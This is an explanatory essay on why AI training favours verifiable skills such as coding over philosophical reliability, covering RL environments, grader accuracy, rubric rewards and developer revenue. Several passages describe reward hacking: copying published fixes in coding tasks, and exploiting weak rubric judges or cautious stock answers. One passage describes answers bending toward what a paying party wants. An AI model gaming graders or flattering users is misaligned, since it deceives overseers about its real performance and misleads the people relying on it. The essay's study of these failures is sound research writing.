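# How Commercial Demand and Benchmarks Steer AI Training Toward Verifiable Skills

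## The argument that markets and tests steer AI training away from philosophy

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are much better at some things than at others. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 independent experts described their abilities as "jagged" because they do well on difficult problems in mathematics, programming and science but poorly on tasks that look simpler, such as counting the objects in a picture. Some of this unevenness comes from developers' choices about which abilities to spend their limited money, staff and computing power on.

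Several writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, expect philosophical reasoning to be among the abilities that AI training neglects. They argue that developers improve most quickly the skills they can grade, sell and compare on public tests, and that answers to philosophical questions do poorly on all three. "Grade" is meant fairly literally here, so judging the argument takes some knowledge of how developers train a model.

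### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the program does better at some task. In pretraining, the task is to predict the next word throughout an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has picked up a great deal of grammar, fact and argument, including good and bad philosophy in whatever proportions people wrote them. A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully.

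Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RL from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and the score reflects their preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards, the grader is usually a program that runs the model's code against tests or compares its final number with an answer key. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can run enormous numbers of them.

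Developers can train a model on philosophical questions with either kind of RL, but neither is well suited to them. Human raters can score an essay on animal rights, but their scores mostly reflect whether they like it. A program that checks answers needs a correct answer to compare against, which philosophical questions often lack.

Developers have shifted from training on human preferences toward reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that this method offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute" developers had meant for pretraining, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog. He attributed most of that year's progress to much longer RL runs on models of about the same size. Training on human preferences had always been short by comparison. Karpathy explained that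 developers can train against an objective score for far longer because it is harder for a model to game.

### Philosophical competence and philosophical reliability

Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions that have no accepted method for answering them. Philosophical reliability means exercising that competence consistently, including on unfamiliar questions, and expressing doubt when it is warranted. People can easily mistake other qualities for either of these.

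Suppose a member of a hospital's research ethics board asks a model whether pigs have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, and whether that rules out a painful experiment. Any current model will answer fluently, and probably with a fair account of what utilitarians and Kantians have written about animals. If the board member mentions that the hospital has already paid for the study, a model whose training relied on human ratings may also shift towards saying the experiment is permissible. A philosophically competent answer would have to analyse the question itself. It would separate whether a pig can suffer from how much that suffering should matter, and it would notice that a principle strict enough to exclude pigs might also exclude some human patients.

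Now the board member asks the same thing about the AI model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models, calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". People usually guess at another being's capacity to suffer from how closely its body and behaviour resemble their own, and a language model resembles people in an odd selection of ways. The document also acknowledges that Anthropic's commercial incentive might affect the traits the company brings out in Claude. A reliable adviser would apply the same standards to the model as to the pig, give the same assessment to a researcher as to an animal rights campaigner, and be clear about where the evidence runs out.

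Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) makes a closely related distinction between capability and disposition. An AI might be able to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and still not be inclined to do it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, though perhaps later than one would like, and worries more about the disposition. If he is right, reliability is most likely to lag. Models already have some competence. *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research group Forethought, places their answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of PhD students. That is one reader's impression of the answers' quality, and it does not cover their consistency.

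Current training methods may discourage models from expressing doubt in particular. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (2026), a post on the newsletter Inspecting Intelligence, explains that an automatic grader typically gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model never loses by guessing. The writer suspects that this habit carries over to questions such as which moral theory is correct, where it is a mistake to answer as if the matter were settled, but knew of nobody who had measured this.

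### The argument step by step

1. Training improves most the skills that developers can grade.
2. Developers invest where customers pay, and customers pay for work they can check.
3. Developers compete in public on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and so they put effort into what a benchmark can score.
4. Philosophical reliability is hard to grade, hard to sell and hard to score.
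5. Skill at checkable work does not transfer to philosophy enough to make up for this.

Conclusion: philosophical reliability will lag behind coding, mathematics and science unless someone pays for it separately.

The conclusion is about relative speed, so it would still hold if models got better at philosophy every year, as long as they got better at programming faster. The argument also needs philosophical reliability to do badly on all three of grading, sales and public scores, because each can separately draw a developer's attention to a skill, and one alone might be enough for that skill to do well.

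Most of this argument is empirical. Revenue figures bear on what customers pay for, and the benchmarks that companies advertise bear on how they compete. Recent progress supports the claim that training most improves the skills developers can grade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have progressed in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where someone can check each step. But there are competing explanations. A LessWrong post, *Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, attributes the slower progress in writing and in research taste (the sense of which problems are worth pursuing) mainly to how much control a model has over its own exploration before it receives feedback. If that is right, better graders alone would not close the gap.

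Experiments must settle how much training on some tasks improves performance on others, an effect called transfer, but philosophers have a stake in the answer. If Timothy Williamson, formerly professor of logic at Oxford, is right that philosophy is one science among others, one would expect a good deal of transfer from the other sciences to philosophy.

The claim that philosophical reliability is hard to grade is partly philosophical, because someone has to say what a right answer would be. Carlsmith points out that researchers in other speculative fields can work around a missing check. Nobody can yet grade a forecast about the distant future, for example, but anyone can grade the same forecaster on questions that resolve next month. Researchers never get this kind of feedback in ethics, where even a consensus of experts may be mistaken. Carlsmith also leaves open that some ethical questions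 have no objectively correct answer. The standard would then be whatever the relevant humans would endorse on reflection, which they may not know. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* names the lack of a working definition, precise enough to tell a successful piece of philosophy from a failure, as the main obstacle to automating the subject. A 2026 Forethought podcast conversation took up the harder question of whether anyone could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own level.

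The difficulty of grading philosophy also limits the exception "unless someone pays". A foundation or government could make up for weak demand by paying a developer directly, but it would still need a way to judge the work. Otherwise, the developer would have an incentive to supply whatever looks most like good philosophy. The argument therefore depends more on the difficulty of grading than on weak demand.

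Developers already train for open-ended judgment, the ability to decide well where competent people disagree and no test settles the matter. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas. Afterwards, the rate of "agentic misalignment" fell to zero in tests where the model acts on its own with software tools and faces a dilemma itself. This counts against the claim that developers neglect such judgment entirely. However, Anthropic could count how often the model misbehaved, and that number gives little indication of whether the advice in the chats was good philosophy.

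### Where the argument came from

The oldest strand of this argument comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who earlier worked on cryptography and cryptocurrency and has written since 2010 about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) starts from a familiar defect of the image generators of the time, which drew splendid landscapes but also people with six fingers. Proposed explanations were that hands take many poses, that any one picture hides part of the hand, and that most hands in the training images are tiny and blurred. Many people were working on the problem, with modest results. One of the better tricks was to tell the generator to leave hands out, which made the hands it drew anyway look better.

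Dai thought that AI's trouble generating hands was "ultimately not a very hard problem", because the anatomy is well understood, developers can always photograph more hands, and anyone can see at a glance when a hand is wrong. Philosophy has the same problems as hands, in that good training data is scarce, a lot of the material labelled "philosophy" is unhelpful, and the subject makes up a small share of the total. But nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or state the principles that make it good, and progress is hard to recognise. Dai observed that more people were visibly working on AI's hands than on its philosophy.

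AI-drawn hands did improve, as Dai noted in a later comment, but leading models still could not count the fingers in an existing picture. Given an image with eight, three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. The improvement in drawing fits the half of the comparison that was easy to test. The other half, about philosophy, is ambiguous, as a commenter under the essay pointed out. "Scarce good data" may mean that good philosophy exists but nobody has sorted it from the rest, or that people cannot tell which examples are good. Money would fix the first problem but do very little for the second. Dai gave some credence to both readings.

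The forum author strawberry calm asked whether philosophy would keep pace with science and technology once AI does much of the work. Strawberry calm argued that this depends on how similar the required capabilities are and on developers' incentives. Developers have a direct incentive to automate science and technology, but they might gain an indirect incentive to automate philosophy if a lack of philosophical progress began to hold science back. Strawberry calm pursued only the question about capabilities, and at first leaned towards Williamson and a fairly hopeful view. By April 2026, in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, strawberry calm thought Dai was more likely to be right, but was not confident.

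Michael Dickens, who writes the blog Philosophical Multicore, reaches a similar forecast based only on how hard philosophy is to measure. Dickens describes philosophy as roughly the problems left over after every problem with a known method of study has moved into its own field, as logic and physics did. Since nobody understands the leftover problems well, nobody knows how to train an AI to be good at them or how to judge whether the training worked. Dickens therefore expects powerful AI to be worse at philosophy than at more measurable skills. Proofs are an exception, because a reader can check them line by line. Some important results in moral philosophy are proofs that a set of individually reasonable principles cannot all be true, though deciding whether such a result is interesting still takes judgment. Dickens also warns against assuming that AI's present weaknesses will last, since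 many of its most impressive abilities are in areas where it was close to useless five years earlier.

Defining philosophy as the questions that still lack a method makes the forecast a little too hard to disprove. A question would stop being philosophical as soon as someone found a method for it, so AI could never be good at philosophy, whatever it achieved. To make the forecast testable, a forecaster would have to name the questions in advance, and could reasonably start with the moral standing of animals and AI systems.

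### What could go wrong

A commenter on the essay about hands asked Dai what harm would follow if AI stayed bad at philosophy. Dai expected efforts to align AI systems more capable than people to fail, and feared that technology would keep advancing faster than the wisdom to handle it, so that people might use it to lock in their present values permanently. Dai also feared that AI systems might become very persuasive while people had no defence against bad philosophical arguments. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A highly capable AI will often be unsure whether some way of influencing a person is acceptable, and it may be unable to ask, because the way it frames the question would determine the reply. Carlsmith worries less than Dai about philosophical error in general, because people make such errors constantly and life goes on, and is more concerned about errors that civilisation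 cannot later undo. More training might not solve the problem. Dickens worries that teaching an AI to be better at philosophy would also make it better at persuading people of false positions, and that people would struggle to notice.

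## Verifiability, and how graded training tasks are built

### What makes a skill verifiable

A skill is verifiable when people can check its results quickly, cheaply and with little dispute. The best-known account of why this matters for AI is Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei starts from the difference in effort between solving a problem and checking a solution. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a finished grid can be checked by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. For other tasks the difference is small, and checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means adding them again. Checking can also be harder than solving. A person can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but researchers would need years to find out whether it improves health. Similarly, checking every factual statement in an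 essay may take longer than writing it.

Work done in advance can make checking easier. A hard competition math problem is trivial to grade with an answer key, and a programmer can run a good set of tests in seconds on code that would take an afternoon to read. Someone has to write the key or the tests, but only once.

Wei's "verifier's law" says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task easy to train on:

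1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a developer can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. This suggests that AI comes to master what people can check, but it is weak evidence about what people cannot check because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that failed the conditions would have struggled to become popular. The forecast that philosophy will lag depends on the law also holding for tasks that people cannot check. For those, Wei offers a mechanism rather than past results: a neural network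 learns most when it can take many small steps and each step carries a clear signal.

In a passage that Willison quoted in November 2025, Karpathy treats verifiability as the extent to which an AI can "practice" a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt, efficient, so that it can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Karpathy later added that ability also depends on whatever the labs "happen to put into the mix". Dubach quotes this remark, from a 2026 talk, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* and gives the jump in chess between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the proof. Verifiability therefore makes a skill easier to train, but a lab still has to decide to train it.

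Four tasks show how quickly the conditions begin to fail. One is a legal memo advising a company on whether it can get out of a contract. The last is an essay on a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A machine scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an exact copy on Mars, and the question is whether the copy is the same person.

| Condition | Sudoku | Bug fix with tests | Legal memo | Essay on personal identity |
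|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes | Mostly | For the law cited, less for the advice | No |
| Time to check | Under a second | Seconds to minutes | An hour or more | Hours, and disputes can last decades |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | As many as there are lawyers to hand | As many as there are philosophers to hand |
| Score follows quality | Exactly | Well, if the tests are good | Loosely | Nobody knows |
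| Solutions easy to rank | Right or wrong | By the share of tests passed | Roughly | Only by one reader's standards |

Bug fixing is the model case of a verifiable skill, but its grading is sometimes unreliable because people write the tests and make mistakes. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the companies that sell training data, reports that a check of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of bug fixes, found material faults in 59.4% of them, and that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. However, an engineer can find and repair a faulty test, and other engineers will agree that it was faulty.

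Only parts of a legal memo can be checked right away. A program can confirm that the cited cases exist, and a lawyer can confirm that they support the memo's claims. But whether the advice was good might not become clear until a court rules two years later, or ever, if the parties settle.

Writing an essay on the Mars traveller easily meets two of Karpathy's three conditions. A developer can reset the task by opening a blank conversation, and a model can write many essays in the time a philosopher takes to read one. The third condition is hard to meet because the essays are difficult to score.

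### Inside one RL environment

An RL environment is a simulated workplace or problem setting, with tasks and graders, in which a developer trains a model. The kind in highest demand starts from a code repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes how such tasks are produced for a public collection called SWE-rebench. Its makers started with 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 repositories and kept those that the project had accepted, that came with a decent description of the problem, and that added or altered tests. A language model wrote instructions for installing each project, and a program ran the tests on the code before and after each change. The makers kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing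 test passed after it, and nothing that used to work had broken. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original changes.

Suppose one of the remaining projects is the software for an online shop, which charges tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code. The builder restores the repository to the day before the fix and puts it in a container, an isolated software environment that a program can create and delete. The prompt is the original complaint. The model reads the files, edits the code, runs it and submits a fix. It does this 64 times, each time in a fresh container with no memory of the other attempts. The grader runs the project's tests on each result and gives a 1 if the failing test now passes and the others still pass, and a 0 otherwise.

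Say that four of the 64 attempts pass. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the spread of the group's scores

The average here is 4/64, or 0.0625. Before the division, each pass is 0.9375 above the average and each failure is 0.0625 below it. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text of the four successful attempts much more likely and the text of the sixty failures slightly less likely. The model gets no explanation of why the four fixes worked, but repeating these adjustments over thousands of tasks makes it better at programming.

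If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Builders therefore need tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model. In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI, some at AI developers and some at the start-ups that sell to them. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

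All this repetition is necessary because a pass or fail carries so little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that in pretraining, a model gets roughly three bits of information from each token (a word or piece of a word) it tries to predict. In RL with a pass/fail grader, it may write 10,000 tokens to get a single bit, or a million for the longest tasks. The essay cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a forum comment. Even so, training this way requires grading an enormous number of attempts, so a grader that takes an hour per attempt is too slow.

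A model under this kind of pressure also finds the grader's mistakes. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality in an environment. In a coding task, the model might search for the published solution, or look ahead in the repository's history and copy the real fix. One interviewee summarized the requirement as soundness, meaning that a high score must show that the model actually solved the task. Builders rarely achieve this on the first try, and one founder described "many many iterations". Reward hacking remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

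### What developers pay for tasks

Most of the people Barber and Denain spoke to put the price of one task between $200 and $2,000. Very complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training, so a cheap, badly made task can waste more money than it saves. The environments around the tasks cost extra. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One interviewee put the price of a faithful copy of a product like the office chat program Slack at about $300,000. Developers pay four to five times as much if the seller agrees not to supply anyone else.

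Builders started with mathematics and code, where graders are easiest to write. By early 2026 code was still in great demand, but one interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking", and the growth was in office work: filing an expense report, building a pivot table, updating customer records in a copy of Salesforce. The founder of one environment company explained that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Philosophy does poorly on both criteria. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a company that recruits experts to create training data, similarly writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that labs "want models that do economically valuable work". Foody has a commercial interest in this claim, but also sees what labs order.

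Total spending is harder to establish. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare that with OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research computing, about $19 billion. More recent figures cover training data in general. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build large AI models, according to a financial document reported by The Information and relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts. In July it bought Deeptune, which designs RL environments, and in November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies,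 according to Forbes reporting relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The EconoTimes article adds that nobody has published a separate estimate for RL environments.

Buyers are also becoming stricter. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes Chinese developers who compare models trained with and without a supplier's data, and permanently drop suppliers whose data made no difference. This is a sensible defence in a market full of padded and recycled material, but it would also rule out a supplier of philosophical training data, because there is no agreed measurement that would show the difference.

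### How accurate a grader has to be

Up to a point, a builder can compensate for a noisy grader by collecting more verdicts from it. Suppose a builder trains on comparisons between two answers and wants each comparison to be right 95% of the time. A single verdict is enough if the grader picks the better answer 99% of the time. If the grader is right only 60% of the time, the builder collects several independent verdicts and goes with the majority.

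If a grader is right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 65 independent verdicts to be right 95% of the time. On average, 39 of the 65 verdicts will be right, with a standard deviation of √(65 × 0.6 × 0.4), or just under 4. A correct majority needs 33, so the vote goes wrong when the number of correct verdicts falls at least about 1.65 standard deviations below average, which happens about one time in twenty. The number of verdicts needed rises steeply as accuracy falls, from 15 at 70% accuracy to about 270 at 55%. A verdict that is right 99% of the time carries about 0.92 bits of information, and one that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03.

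Sixty-five verdicts from a program cost next to nothing. The more serious difficulty is the word "independent". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score that a model judge gives an answer as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise differs from one verdict to the next, so averaging many verdicts shrinks it towards zero. Averaging does not reduce bias, which is any error the judges share, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that praise themselves.

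Suppose instead that the graders in the example are still right 60% of the time overall, but on one pair in ten they all prefer the worse answer for the same reason, and on the other nine each verdict is right two times in three. Adding more verdicts quickly makes the majority more accurate on the nine pairs but never on the tenth, so even with a million verdicts the builder can't get past 90%. Training makes this worse, because the algorithm rewards whatever earns a high score, and answers that exploit a shared bias reliably earn one.

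### An attempt at an environment for philosophy

The Mars traveller question can be made into a training task in the same way. The prompt asks whether the copy is the same person as the traveller and requires an argument. The model writes 64 essays. Since no test suite exists, two philosophers each spend half an hour reading every essay, at an assumed $100 an hour. Grading therefore takes 64 hours and costs $6,400.

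The $6,400 for a philosophy task covers only one pass. The philosophers have to read a new batch of essays every time the model returns to the question, and training has to wait while they do. A coding task may cost $2,000 to build, but its tests can then be run any number of times free of charge. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model. A single pass over the same number of philosophy tasks would cost about $158 million and take nearly 800 philosophers a full working year.

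These sums are large, but a company that has discussed a billion-dollar budget for environments could conceivably pay them. The problem is what the $6,400 would buy.

Suppose one of the philosophers thinks personal identity consists in the continuity of memories and character, so the traveller survives, and the other thinks it consists in the continuity of a living body, so the traveller dies. Both try to grade fairly. An excellent essay for survival gets 9 out of 10 from the first and 4 from the second, and an excellent essay against it gets the reverse, so each averages 6.5. A neat survey of the literature that ends by calling the question difficult gets 7 from both. The algorithm therefore makes neat surveys more likely, and the model learns to avoid the question even though nobody has made a mistake.

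Choosing two philosophers who agree would remove the conflict, but they might agree because they had the same teachers, and adding more readers would not average out that shared bias. Half an hour is also a short time to find a subtle error, and a model that produces thousands of essays graded this way will learn which errors readers miss in that time, even though no one intends it. By the fortieth essay on the same traveller, a good point may seem stale to a reader who has already seen it thirty times.

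When no attempt at a coding task succeeds, its builders ask another expert to solve it without seeing the answer. If the expert succeeds, the builders know the task is fair. Asking a third philosopher about the Mars traveller would not show whether that task was fair, whatever conclusion the philosopher reached.

If philosophers are noisy but unbiased, and pick the better of two essays 60% of the time, 65 independent verdicts would give one trustworthy comparison. Reading two essays takes an hour, so at $100 an hour the verdicts would cost $6,500, about as much as scoring all 64 essays once. The 60% is a made-up figure, and measuring the real one would require knowing which essay was better. Researchers can measure how often philosophers agree with each other, but that doesn't show how often they are right.

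### Rubrics and model judges

The main reply to all this is that developers can now grade answers without a test suite or many human readers. Experts can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains, and a model can check each answer against it. By August 2026, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) could describe training on rubrics as a standard method for tasks without verifiable answers. If the method works for philosophy, it undermines the premise that philosophical reliability is hard to grade.

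Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic recipe at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Each question comes with its own list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

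An ordinary coding or mathematics grader is a rubric with a single criterion. Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science, and used language models to write the rubrics from reference answers. "Essential" criteria had a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7, "optional" ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, which cover the formula, the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation, the use of the patient's data, the severity of the condition and the danger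 of overcorrection. With the weights above, they add up to 5.3 points. An answer might apply the formula correctly to the patient's data but recommend all 780 at once. A strict judge gives it 1.7 points, or 32%, with nothing for the calculation steps, because that criterion also requires the answer to mention the reduced dose. A judge who overlooks that requirement gives this unsafe answer 45%.

Despite these weaknesses, training with rubrics improved the model. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared it with the same model trained only on the judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. Rubrics raised the score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The science result is more reassuring because those questions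 were scored against an answer key, so learning to please a judge would not help. The best version had the judge read the rubric and give a single overall mark, which worked better than adding up the weights.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on philosophy. On 1,000 of the HealthBench conversations, a model trained on the judge's unaided impression scored 23.9%. Training on rubrics that a model had written from a reference answer gave a score of 35.9%, and training on rubrics written without one gave 32.0%. So about two thirds of the gain remained without a reference answer. This is better news for philosophy than one might expect, although the gains were still measured by the physicians' criteria. Only 377 of the 20,166 medical questions, about 2%, were about medical ethics, and Gunjal and colleagues do not report the model's results on them separately.

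The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that builds on this recipe. In some of it, combining verifiable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone. In other work, rubrics penalised bad steps in mathematical arguments that happened to reach the right number.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn when they train on rubrics for a long time. The team was also at Scale AI and included some of the people behind the original recipe. They trained the same kind of small model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share of these credits that three leading models from different companies all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during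 training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common failure was the one in the bicarbonate example, where a criterion demands two things and the judge gives credit when the answer meets only one.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that using a better judge was not enough, because the rubric itself was incomplete. They compared the answers of the medical model trained under the strong judge with those of the original model before that training. Three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness but lower on everything else, by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

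Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the rubrics is the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference to the score, perhaps because models are poor at guessing in advance which mistakes will matter.

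These findings are limited because the checkers were themselves models, each configuration was trained only once, and the link between the lopsided rubrics and the worse answers is a correlation. The model being trained was also small by current standards, though the growth in bad credits from the weak judge appeared at three model sizes. Researchers are working on fixes. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of criteria at every training step so that the model cannot settle into satisfying a fixed list. This improved scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on hard medical questions and 7% on research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and fix defective criteria before training starts. The gains from *Rubric Dropout* are too small to close a gap like the one between 85.8% and 21.6%, but the field is less than two years old and its methods may still improve.

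### What a rubric for philosophy could capture

A philosopher could write a decent rubric for an essay on the Mars traveller in an afternoon. The essay should say what would make the copy the same person as the traveller, and deal with the variant in which the machine makes two copies, since two people cannot both be identical to one. It should describe the view that identity depends on a living body in terms that someone who holds it would accept. It should also separate the question of whether the copy is the traveller from the question of whether the traveller has reason to care. A model judge could apply all of these criteria today for cents. Universities mark undergraduate essays in much the same way, and the marks distinguish poor work from competent work.

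Rubrics are less good at distinguishing competent work from excellent work, and the neglect argument is about that difference. Every item on that list rewards the essay for containing something, so training on it would probably produce longer essays that mention everything, similar to what Mahmoud and colleagues saw in medicine. Philosophical errors tend not to be omissions. An essay may use "survive" in one sense in its second paragraph and in another in its fifth, and its conclusion may depend on the switch. A rubric can include "does not change the meaning of its terms", but the judge then has to notice the change, which is a philosophical skill that the training was supposed to produce.

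Whoever writes a rubric also decides what counts as a good answer. If the rubric rewards the essay for concluding that the traveller dies, it trains the model to argue one side. If it leaves the conclusion out, it can reward a well-organised case for a false view as highly as a case for the true one. Either way, the essay earns nothing for a new idea that the rubric's writer had not thought of.

Philosophy has some of the asymmetry that Wei describes, because counterexamples are hard to think of and often quick to check. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two cases in which a person has a justified true belief that does not seem to be knowledge, and most philosophers who read it stopped defining knowledge as justified true belief. A developer could give a model a proposed definition, ask for a counterexample, and have a judge decide within minutes whether the case fits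 the definition but does not seem to be an example of the thing defined. This would train the model to attack positions, which is a large part of philosophy, but would give it little practice in deciding what to believe when every position has a counterexample.

Some aspects of reliability can be checked even where competence can't. For example, a program can ask a model the ethics board's question about pigs twice, mentioning only once that the hospital has already paid for the study, and check whether the conclusion changes. No one needs to know the right answer to see that the payment should not change it. The same test works if the question comes from a researcher in one version and an animal rights campaigner in the other. This kind of test meets Wei's conditions about as well as a coding task does, and a developer could generate thousands of such pairs. However, a model could easily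 hack it by answering every question about animals with the same cautious paragraph, which would get full marks.

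## What customers pay for: coding, science and office work

A developer could cheaply generate thousands of those paired questions about pigs and hospital budgets, but it would need a reason to do so. Companies usually improve a product because customers will pay more for a better one. The neglect argument assumes that customers will pay more for a model that is better at coding, but not for one that is better at philosophy.

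Commercial demand here means willingness to pay, which is separate from how often people use a model and how much good it does. The online shop that charges tax twice would gladly spend $50 on a fix, because an engineer would cost several hundred dollars and each day of delay leads to more refunds. The member of the ethics board may ask the same model the question about pigs on a free account. The answer could easily matter more than the tax fix, at least for the pigs' welfare, but the developer earns nothing from it and wouldn't earn anything by improving it.

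A developer may care about more than revenue. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, that the law requires it, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. But it also has to pay its bills, and by November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

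### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched that of all of 2025. It then rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan, who cites a prospectus amendment that Anthropic filed on November 2. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the two quarters.

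Most of the money seems to come from organisations. In *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026), Rijo reported that more than 11,900 organisations and heavy individual users had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year, up from the 500 or so that Anthropic had reported in February. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $8.3 billion in total, or an average of $1.7 billion each.

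Office workers who don't write code spend far less. Those on Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, average under $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, about 2.5 million of them would bring in as much as one average member of the top five.

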